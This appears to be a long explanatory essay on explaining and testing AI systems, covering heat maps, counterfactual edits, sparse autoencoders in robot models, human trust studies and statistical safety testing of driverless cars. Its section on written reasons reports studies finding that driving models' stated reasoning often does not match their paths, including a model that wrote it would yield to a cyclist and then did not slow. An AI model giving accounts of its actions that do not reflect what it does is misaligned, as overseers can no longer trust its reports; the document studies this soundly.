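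The engineer can use this method on the gun detector without first guessing the shortcut. If most of the training pictures of guns came from one brand of camera, a group of maps might highlight that brand's time stamp. A cue that always appears in the same place is probably the easiest to find, since the program compares maps by position. The shine of foil can appear anywhere, so the maps that highlight it might be scattered over many groups. Any faults in the heat maps also affect the method's results, so pasting the tag onto the car was an important part of the evidence.

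In 2025 Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues found similar shortcuts in models trained on images without category labels. Engineers often build specialised detectors on top of such models, and a detector can inherit a shortcut even if its own training images are clean. One detector for manufacturing defects relied partly on fine noise in the images. It missed more defects when the researchers resized the images with a smoother method, which an engineer would normally consider an improvement.

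### The smallest change that alters the decision

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have led to a different decision. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed finding one by searching for the x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ(F(x′) − t)²

where d is the distance from the original, t is the desired score, and λ sets how much it matters to reach that score. For a loan application, the answer might be that the bank would have approved it if the applicant had earned £3,000 more.

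The same search works badly on photographs, because the smallest change that alters a network's decision is usually an adversarial one, too faint to see. Such a change affects the score but doesn't help explain how the network responds to crisp packets. Researchers therefore use image generators to limit the search to realistic pictures. The result might be a picture of the same student with the packet unfolded, which scores 0.30. Other realistic changes might lower the score just as much, and the generator may also alter something else, such as the light on the student's hand.

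An engineer can also choose what to change. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this for driving models by erasing objects from camera footage. Software found the object in each frame, people corrected its outline, and an image generator filled in the background. The generator also had to remove the object's shadows and reflections. The researchers threw out cases where the edit left a clue, such as the red glare of an erased car's tail lights.

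The engineer can learn more about the packet's role from two edits than from one. Suppose the score falls from 0.90 to 0.20 when the engineer erases the packet and leaves the hand where it was, and also when the engineer keeps the packet but moves the hand away from the hip. The high score then depends on both the packet and the hand's position, and each side in the Kenwood dispute could have been half right.

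### Features inside the network

As a network processes a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. Some methods search these lists for patterns that correspond to things people have words for.

In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues published one such method, TCAV. To use it on the gun detector, an engineer collects pictures of hands at the hip and random pictures, records a layer's activations for both, and fits a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The direction v that points straight across the boundary towards the hip pictures represents the concept of a hand at the hip. The engineer then gathers many photographs in which the detector reports a gun and calculates how often the score would rise if the activations a moved slightly along v, which is when ∇F(a) · v is positive. If this happens far more often than for random directions, hand position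 probably raises the score. But the engineer has to think of the concept first, and if most of the hip pictures were taken outdoors, v may represent daylight instead.

A network can also contain information that it hardly uses. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied the vision-language-action models that control robots. They used the models' activations to identify, with over 99 percent accuracy, what kind of instruction a robot had received. Yet when they told a robot running the model π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

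Sparse autoencoders find directions without a list of concepts. Networks seem to store more concepts in a layer than the layer has numbers, so each number takes part in representing many of them. The autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations x as a list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from it:

z = TopK(W_enc x), x̂ = W_dec z

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec until x̂ is close to x. Each entry in z is called a feature, and researchers try to name it by looking at when it is large.

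In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) could make sense of 95 of 120 features sampled from two robot models. But most features seemed to represent particular training demonstrations instead of general actions such as grasping. Automatic classifiers put this share at 89 to more than 99 percent, depending on the model and its training data. The researchers fitted each classifier to only 30 hand-labelled features, so the percentages are rough, but they are consistent with how such robots fail when someone rearranges the scene.

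A feature's name is only a hypothesis until someone changes the feature and watches what the robot does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) increased the activity of neurons associated with words such as "low" and "slow". In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features that change at key moments in a movement, such as when the gripper closes. The table lists the main effects these groups observed.

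| Researchers | What they changed | What the robot did | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | Increased "low" neurons | Carried a toy along a lower path | Real arm |
| Swann and colleagues | Increased a feature for lining up with an object | Hovered above the object without grasping it | Simulation |
| Swann and colleagues | Increased a feature for carrying | Skipped the grasp and went to the destination | Simulation |
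| Jin and colleagues | Silenced top-ranked features of OpenVLA, one at a time | Succeeded 48.8% of the time on average, down from 68.0% | Simulation |
| Jin and colleagues | Increased single features of π0.5 | Lifted a bowl 6 to 7 cm higher | Simulation |
| Jin and colleagues | Suppressed features of π0.5 | Ended up further from the chips it was told to approach | Real arm |
| Grant and colleagues | Replaced π0.5's activations with those from another task | Followed the other task's path in 99.6% of episodes | Simulation |
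| Grant and colleagues | The same | Did the other task in 26 of 26 trials one way round and 18 of 26 the other | Real arm |

Other findings were less well confirmed. Increasing the activity of the "slow" neurons made the model predict shorter movements, but Häon and colleagues did not have the arm carry them out. The "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. Swann and colleagues report that many features that seemed to have a clear meaning did not steer the robot reliably. In the study by Grant and colleagues, silencing a single feature made no difference in 28 to 92 percent of the cases tested, depending on the model, perhaps because other features carried the same information.

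A large effect can also be uninformative. When Jin and colleagues silenced top-ranked features in the part of π0.5 that generates movements, success usually fell from 96 percent to almost nothing, but disabling the robot in any other way would have had the same result. The higher lift of the bowl is more informative because the robot still completed the task in all 50 trials at the strength that added 6 to 7 cm. But one of the two features responsible came from a random sample, and the researchers don't know what either represents.

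Autoencoders also leave out important information. At one layer of OpenVLA, the rebuilt activations matched 99.9 percent of the variation in the originals, yet the robot failed every time Jin and colleagues substituted them. Small errors in its movements built up until it stalled.

An experiment by Grant and colleagues reveals the most about why robots fail in rearranged scenes. They recorded activations while π0.5 did one task, then inserted them when the model was given a different scene. If the activations had meant "pick up the soup", the robot should have looked for the soup, but it repeated the old path. In a test with a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its place in the recording, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Without the inserted activations, it went to the moved object. However, the researchers had replaced activations near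 the end of the part of the model that generates movements, where one would expect to find positions rather than goals. The effect was also much weaker in two other models, at 52 and 57 percent.

This kind of test would be much easier to run on a gun detector, because it needs no robot. An engineer could turn off a feature that responds to hands at the hip, rerun the detector on 10,000 stored photographs, and count how many false alerts disappear and how many real guns it now misses.

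### Reasons written by the model

Some driving models write out a reason before they act. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that writes a sentence, for example that the car should nudge left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side of the lane, and then generates a path for the next six seconds. The part that generates the path receives information from both the camera images and the sentence, so the sentence can influence the path but doesn't necessarily do so.

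The model learned to write such sentences from labelled videos of human driving. Annotators watched two seconds of video and marked anything that might affect the driver. They watched the next six seconds only after doing this, then picked out the driver's decision and wrote down its cause. This order stopped them from explaining a decision by something that happened later. Nvidia planned to have people label or check about a tenth of the data and models such as GPT-5 label the rest. Both kinds of label give the reason an onlooker would infer, which may not have been the driver's.

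According to *Alpamayo-R1*, a model that only imitates such examples may write explanations that contradict its path. Nvidia therefore added a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded the model when its explanation matched its path, and reports that this improved consistency by 37 percent.

To test whether the text affects the path, Manalu and colleagues edited the text but not the images. They might change "nudge left" to "nudge right", or a decision to stop into one to keep going. To allow for a model's sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, then compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras. The last column of the table shows how often the path in unedited runs ended on the side that the text had named.

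| Model | Effect of changing the text's meaning, compared with blanking the cameras | Effect of deleting the text | Path matched the stated left or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 14–19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 2–15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| AutoVLA | 1–10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |

The path taken by AutoVLA, a model from another group, usually matched the text it had written, but changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. Both probably came from the images and the driving instruction. The text therefore predicts the model's steering fairly well but is a poor explanation of it.

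For Alpamayo-1.5, the meaning of the text mattered more, but the direction it stated was no more accurate than chance. The edits also changed decisions about speed, so the text may influence braking more than steering. The measure of direction could also be unfair to this model, because a car that nudges right on a road that bends left will still end up to the left of its original heading. The version of Alpamayo-R1 in the test had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so its result is weak evidence about the model in Nvidia's paper.

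*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion, that the written reasoning of driving models is decorative. It gave models contradictory reasons for the same scene that called for an emergency stop, a turn or hard acceleration. The models produced nearly identical paths as long as they could use the images or the car's recent motion. "Decorative" is too strong for Alpamayo-1.5 if Manalu and colleagues are right.

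The text changes with the images. When Manalu and colleagues erased from the images an object that a model had named, the model's new text never described the object as still there. But the model's new path did not always follow the new text.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to train a driving model to be more faithful. They built a second model to check whether the description of the scene matched the images, whether each step of reasoning followed from the last, and whether the path matched the reasoning. They then rewarded the driving model for passing these checks. On German roads, which were not in the training data, 61 percent of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43 percent for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The more consistent model's paths were slightly less accurate.

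They also added artificial hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. Their model gave an appropriate reason and a matching path in about five scenes (7.6 percent), and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in about three (4.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, but then steered without slowing down. All the models did badly, but none had trained on artificial images, and another AI model judged the answers.

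Foutter and colleagues note that even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that the text is faithful, since a model could write a sensible reason and compute the path separately. The same would be true of a gun detector that wrote "dark object with a barrel, held at the hip". An engineer could use that explanation to choose what to test, but would have to change the barrel and the position at the hip in the photograph to learn whether either one affected the detector's output.

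### Models built to be readable

Engineers can also design a network so that it must base its decision on concepts people understand. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues developed in 2020, one network scores a picture for a list of named concepts, and a simple formula computes the decision from those scores alone.

Suppose a gun detector of this kind scores the student's photograph 0.9 for "barrel", 0.8 for "held by a grip" and 0.1 for "food packaging". It adds them up with fixed weights:

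3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.1 − 2 = 1.9

A standard formula turns the total of 1.9 into a probability of 87 percent. A reviewer can see that the detector has found a barrel where there is none. Setting the barrel's score to zero lowers the total to −0.8 and the probability to 31 percent. But the reviewer still can't see why the detector found a barrel, because the detector is itself an opaque network.

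Koh and colleagues tried their design on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, with concepts such as wing colour. It identified the bird correctly in about 80 percent of photographs, compared with about 82 percent for an ordinary network. When they trained the two parts separately, accuracy fell to about 76 percent. On knee X-rays, the readable models were at least as accurate as the ordinary one. How much accuracy is lost depends on whether the chosen concepts include the information the task requires. Someone also has to label the concepts in the training pictures, which for a gun detector could mean marking barrels only a few pixels long.

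Training both parts together gives better accuracy partly because the concept scores can carry extra information, as Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021. The first network might give "barrel" 0.83 instead of 0.81 to signal that the picture was taken outdoors. The score would still be labelled "barrel", but it would also contain information about the setting.

In 2019 Chaofan Chen and colleagues published another readable design, which compares parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures. It might justify an alert by showing that the packet resembles a particular pistol grip. But the two may be alike only by the network's own measure. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues added noise to pictures or compressed them, which changed the parts such a model matched, though a person would hardly have noticed the difference.

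### Before the detector goes into a school

Which of these methods someone can use depends on what they can access. A school district can usually submit pictures to a detector and see the scores, but only the vendor has the weights and the training data.

| Method | What it requires | What it could reveal about the gun detector | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps and integrated gradients | Weights | The score depends on the car park | What it is about the car park that matters |
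| LIME | Scores for submitted pictures | The same, without the weights | Whether the detector treats half-grey pictures like real ones |
| Grouped heat maps | Weights and a large collection of pictures | A time stamp that nobody suspected | Shortcuts based on cues missing from the collection |
| Counterfactual edits | Scores for submitted pictures | A packet at the hip sets it off, but not one at arm's length | The effect of changes that nobody tried |
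| Concept directions and sparse features | Weights and activations | Silencing one feature removes many false alerts | What the feature represents in other scenes |
| Written reasons | A model that produces them | Which edits to try first | Whether the reason had any effect on the alert |
| Concept bottleneck | A detector designed this way, with labelled concepts | It sees barrels on folded packets | Why it sees them |

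Counterfactual edits are probably the best choice for a district, because they need no cooperation beyond access to the scores and they measure the effect of a change directly. A district could learn a good deal in an afternoon by editing a few dozen photographs of phones, packets and clarinets. But explaining an error does not show how often it will happen. A district that learns that foil at hip height sets off the detector still has to run the software on footage from its own cameras to find out how many alerts a week that will cause.

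## Whether explanations improve human judgement, and whether they are needed

A guard or a passenger has no time to edit photographs, and at best sees an explanation next to a single decision. Designers hope such explanations will help people accept sound decisions and question bad ones, but in many experiments, people who saw explanations accepted more decisions whether they were right or wrong.

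### What explanations do to trust

*When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (Army Research Laboratory, 2019) describes a study in which participants watched a simulated ground robot accompany an infantry squad across a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to what they encountered, but the robot sometimes misunderstood it. The robot always gave a reason for its actions and said what result it expected, and in some trials it also showed the logic behind its decisions.

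The robot's reliability determined how much people trusted it, whatever information it showed. After seeing one error, participants rated it as less reliable, even if it made no more. Their ratings slowly recovered, but their confidence in those ratings did not. The extra information raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Every participant got some explanation, so the study compares more explanation with less and doesn't test the effect of having none. It also measured trust, and a good explanation of an unreliable robot should lower trust.

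A wrong explanation can reduce people's trust in a machine even when the machine acts correctly. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated driverless car that always drove safely and lawfully. Each person saw the same drives with three different explanations.

| Example, when a pedestrian is crossing | Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | Would rely on the car |
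|---|---|---|
| "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | 5.16 | 37% |
| Braking, because of a cyclist | 3.68 | 24% |
| Merging right, because of a cyclist | 2.84 | 16% |

The participants may have had good reason to lose confidence, though the drop surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving was identical. A car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have failed to recognise the pedestrian, as Uber's car did in Tempe. Trusting the car less is reasonable if the same process produces the explanation and the steering. In driving models that write out their reasons, the explanation is often weakly connected to the steering, and a passenger cannot tell how weakly.

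People also overlook flaws in explanations. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had removed a step from some chains of reasoning and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust in the model (1–7) |
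|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing a step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradictory | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Containing an invention | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers who reported an error tended to trust the model less, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as before. Even sound reasoning scored below the middle of the trust scale. Trust correlated more strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82) than with error detection (−0.45), so some readers may have found a flaw because they already disagreed with the verdict and went looking for one. A confident tone cut the odds of reporting an error by about 40 percent. Readers were worst at noticing missing steps, which were also the most common fault in the reasoning of six real models.

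### What explanations do to accuracy

An explanation could lower trust and still help people decide well, so accuracy is a better test than trust. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and an AI were about equally good: judging whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and answering logic questions from a law-school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. With the words that influenced the AI highlighted, people were right 88 percent of the time, and explanations written by a person did no better.

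On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent on the AI's mistakes, perhaps because people working alone would not have made most of those mistakes. Participants saw the right answer after every review, so they may have learned from a few blatant errors to ignore the AI. If so, explanations are less likely to make people accept an error that a person would not make than a plausible one.

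In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people science and maths problems that were too hard for them, with answers from a language model that was right half the time. Each group had 25 people. The last column is calculated from the reported acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
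|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | about 54% |
| An argument for it | 75% | about 57% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | about 53% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | about 52% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | about 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support "only", because the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and people shown either kind of explanation were 60.4 percent accurate overall. People who saw no explanation were 53.8 percent accurate, but with so few participants the difference could be chance. Presenting the case against an answer is still promising, and a gun detector could do it easily by showing a reviewer its most similar past false alarms.

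*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. Explanations made no significant difference, but it did matter whether people or the AI were better to begin with. In one set of experiments, people judged bird pictures correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent and the AI 73 percent, but together they scored 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

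### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

One kind of explanation can help even when explanations do not help on average. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The highlighting made people less likely to accept wrong answers in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but made no clear difference in small or medium ones.

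Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a choice between costs. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability q, a wrong final answer costs L, solving the maze alone takes effort worth s, and checking the route takes effort worth v and always reveals an error. Accepting the answer then costs qL on average. Checking costs v + qs, because a person who finds an error still has to solve the maze. Checking is the cheapest choice only if

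v < (1 − q)s and v < q(L − s)

The first condition is that checking must cost clearly less than doing the task. The second is that errors must be common or serious enough to be worth looking for. The table uses invented costs in cents, with L = 100 and v = 5.

| Case | Accept | Solve alone | Check the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, AI wrong 20% of the time | 20 | 30 | **11** |
| Small maze, AI wrong 20% of the time | 20 | **4** | 5.8 |
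| Large maze, AI wrong 1% of the time | **1** | 30 | 5.3 |

In the last case, a sensible person stops reading the explanations. Consistent with this account, people in further experiments accepted fewer wrong answers when the route was easier to check and when a right answer paid more. The mazes favoured explanations, though, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, such as a route through a wall, whereas a faulty gun detector gives no such sign.

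*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from 29 earlier comparisons. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, for example by quoting the passage that contained it, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did as well without the explanation. Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted the studies, which probably makes the pattern look stronger than it is. But *PaperTrail* (2026) describes similar findings from experiments with language models, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check made them rely less on wrong ones.

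A heat map over a supposed gun doesn't help a reviewer decide whether the object is a gun, but a sharper picture or the ten seconds of video before the alert would.

For non-human errors, s is small almost by definition. Anyone who looks down the alley can see the utility pole, and checking an explanation would be no quicker. The hard part is getting someone to look at the right moment after hours without a problem. An explanation can help with that only by drawing attention to the scene, which a plain alert could do as well.

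### Readable models or proven reliability

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. An explanation of a black box, she holds, must be wrong in places, because a perfectly faithful one would be equivalent to the model and make it unnecessary. She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful entries, such as a criminal record. American courts have used a proprietary tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, three rules that a defendant could read and dispute did about as well. They predicted an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

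Her case is harder to make for systems that use camera images, since a single pixel means nothing on its own. Readable models also haven't helped users make better decisions. Fok and Weld report that these models have no significant advantage over explanations added afterwards. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people who could see the workings of a simple model of apartment prices were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

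The people who build a system may gain more from explanations. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same thing and decided not to use it on patients.

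In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London answered demands for explanation with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Medical theories have often been wrong, so careful trials are a better reason to use a treatment than a plausible account of how it works. London would hold an opaque system to the same standard, requiring proof that it is accurate for a particular use.

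In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a more general form of this position, which they call computational reliabilism. They argue that a person is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it usually gives correct results, even if nobody can follow that process. Evidence that the process is reliable can come from formal checks of the software, from varying its inputs and assumptions, from its history of successes and failures, and from expert knowledge. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the idea to medicine, but cautioned that a justified belief doesn't settle what a doctor should do.

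A reliabilist can accept the pneumonia case, because the network had proved accurate at predicting deaths among patients who got the usual care, but nobody had shown that it was reliable for deciding whom to send home. The disagreement is over how to find such a fault. A trial would have found it at some risk to people with asthma, while the readable model revealed it without that risk. That is a good reason to build a readable model where possible, if only to see what a model would learn from the data. Nobody yet has an equally readable substitute for a network that recognises pedestrians, so trust in such a network has to depend mostly on proof that it is reliable.

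### The double standard

People can't explain their own decisions very well either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque machines overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and so ask more of machines than of people. We justify our decisions by giving our beliefs and aims, and we don't expect judges to describe what happened in their brains. Zerilli and his colleagues think machines' decisions should be explained in the same everyday terms.

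Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard can be justified. They describe two kinds of situation in which an algorithm should be more transparent than a person, and apply their argument to automated transport.

Non-human errors give them a further argument. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, on a few ordinary roads, and then lets the learner drive anywhere in the country. Nobody tests whether the learner can recognise a pole without a kerb or a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The examiner can leave these out because the learner has much the same eyes and fear of injury as everyone else, and will probably fail when others do, through being tired, drunk, hurried or overconfident. Traffic law and road design already allow for those failures.

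Everyday reasons depend on the same similarity. If a driver runs over a bag and says "I thought it was empty", we can guess what else that driver would have run over. We could say that the Waymo in Phoenix "thought" the pole wasn't worth avoiding, which is the form of reason Zerilli and colleagues recommend. This is a fair summary of the low damage score, but we can't tell from it whether the car would also have hit a lamp post, or the same pole beside a kerb.

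Their objection still counts against requiring a machine to give a reason for each decision. If people often invent their reasons afterwards, this requirement may only produce more invented reasons. It makes more sense for a stricter standard to require evidence about when the machine fails. Such evidence is easier to gather for machines than for people, because an engineer can run the same network on the same scene a thousand times with one thing changed.

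### Handlers and their animals

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, agrees that trust has never depended on transparency, but takes dogs as the model instead of people. The handler of a military dog can't see into its mind, but trusts it after long acquaintance, can sense when it is likely to misbehave, and is responsible for what it does off the leash. Wood wants soldiers to work with opaque systems in the same way, starting while engineers are still training the systems. The soldiers would learn what data a system was trained on and which mistakes it made, and would try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide whether to use it, and afterwards they would help investigate its failures.

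Wood also argues that people may trust a system that gives no explanations more than one whose explanations are sometimes wrong, because the former is never presented as having an ability it lacks. The results for driverless cars are consistent with the idea that wrong explanations reduce trust, though Kaufman and colleagues didn't test a car that gave no explanations.

Wood points out that the comparison fails in several ways. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or excitement, which a handler can learn to notice, whereas a machine may fail because of bad data or enemy jamming. One machine's mistake can appear in every machine on the network. Soldiers may also grow too attached to a machine, and one ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot.

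Familiarity can also make people trust an animal without making them good at predicting it, as Wood concedes in a note about pet owners. It is less useful with software, because an update can change the system's behaviour overnight in a way that a dog's does not change. A year's experience with Waymo's earlier software would not have warned anyone of the school-bus fault. A handler also needs feedback like that which made people stop following a bad assistant in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The most useful part of Wood's proposal is probably trying to break the system, which is how the Marines exposed the weaknesses of DARPA's sensor in a single day.

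Wood and Rebera argue that, by default, a commander should not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. They treat judgement as a limited supply that fatigue and overload use up. If the enemy opened another front and the commander could no longer deal with every threat, he or she might hand over one narrow task, such as launching interceptors at incoming missiles. On their view, a commander who has delegated and still has more than a little judgement left at the end of the day delegated too early.

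The default is sensible, but the rule about ending the day exhausted leaves people no energy to deal with surprises, such as an opaque system's strangest errors. It also requires tired people to judge how tired they are, although Wood and Rebera would let superiors take the decision away from them. Narrow tasks aren't necessarily safe either. The Patriot battery that destroyed a British jet in 2003 had the narrow task of shooting down missiles.

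Part of the case for human judgement holds despite the evidence on automation bias. A person can notice something that nobody thought to specify, such as that an enemy soldier is bathing, but only if they can see the soldier and not just a symbol marked "target".

### How far a track record can go

If people can't predict a machine's errors by imagining themselves in its place, they can judge it by its record instead. This works well for common events. For example, people can conclude from Waymo's crash record, without understanding its software, that it has caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have on the same kinds of road.

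A driving record provides little evidence about rare conditions. Suppose a car meets a flooded road once in a million miles, the fleet drives two million miles a week, and the company replaces the software every eight weeks. Each version then meets about 16 floods. Even if a version handles all 16 correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Earlier versions add some evidence, because most of the software stays the same, but the school-bus fault came from a change that looked routine. A human driver's good judgement on wet roads is some evidence of good judgement near floods, but we can't assume the same of a network until it has been shown.

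A system's record is also poor evidence of how it will perform against an opponent who is looking for a weakness. KataGo had an excellent record until another program searched for a way to beat it, and a targeting system's perfect record on green trucks doesn't show how it will perform on striped ones. If nobody learns of a system's misses, as with many school gun detectors, even years of use may produce a record only of false alarms.

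For some uses, no adequate track record can exist. Years of peace could show how often the Soviet satellite system that alarmed Stanislav Petrov gave false alarms, but only a real American attack could show whether it would detect one. Short of that, its designers could test the parts and simulate the rest.

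## Testing and auditing before deployment

### What a clean record proves

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises doctors to use the rule of three. If n patients have all survived an operation, the risk of death could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death therefore cannot rule out a risk of about 3 percent.

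If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths, which would take the same cars 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

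The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. Each death raises the distance needed to show the same thing:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row. But in January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human figure also includes deaths that the drivers involved could not have prevented.

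The bigger problem is that Waymo's miles come from more than one system. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. A software update can change that probability, and so can a new city with different weather and road markings. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), NASA needs to qualify a design for its expected conditions only once, however many copies it builds, provided the design does not change.

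If Waymo had to restart its mile count with each software update, it could never drive enough miles to show that its fatality rate is as low as that of human drivers. A fleet that drives two million miles a week and gets new software every eight weeks covers 16 million miles per version. Even with no deaths, those miles would only show that the fatality rate is below about 19 per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the human rate. Miles driven on earlier versions should count toward the total, but not all of them in full.

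Cars that share software are not independent trials either, because one fault can affect all of them in the same storm.

Counting events in test drives works much better when the events are more common. American drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would show that a car does no worse. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove safety by test-driving before release and need other methods.

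### Creating rare conditions

A car that encounters a flooded road once in a million miles would have to drive 300 million miles to encounter 300 of them, but engineers can simulate 300 floods in an afternoon. If the software handles all of them correctly, its failure rate in floods is no more than 1 percent by the rule of three. The car would then drive into floodwater at most once in 100 million miles, provided that the simulated floods resemble real ones.

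More generally, the number of failures per mile is

f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + fₖqₖ + r

where each f is how often a scenario occurs per mile, each q is the chance of failing in it, and r covers failures in scenarios that nobody listed. Testers can measure the q's quickly, but they learn nothing about r, which ordinary driving includes automatically. The utility pole in the Phoenix alley would have belonged to r. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, modelled both approaches and found that neither scenarios nor miles are always better. They also consider it unsettled when testers may stop and how much risk then remains.

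*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels of detail at which engineers describe a scenario. A functional scenario might be the sentence "a car meets a stopped school bus". An abstract one puts this into a formal language that software can process. A logical one adds ranges, such as a speed between 15 and 40 mph, and a concrete one picks exact values. If the scenario has six quantities with ten possible values each, this one sentence yields a million concrete tests, so engineers need a way to choose which to run.

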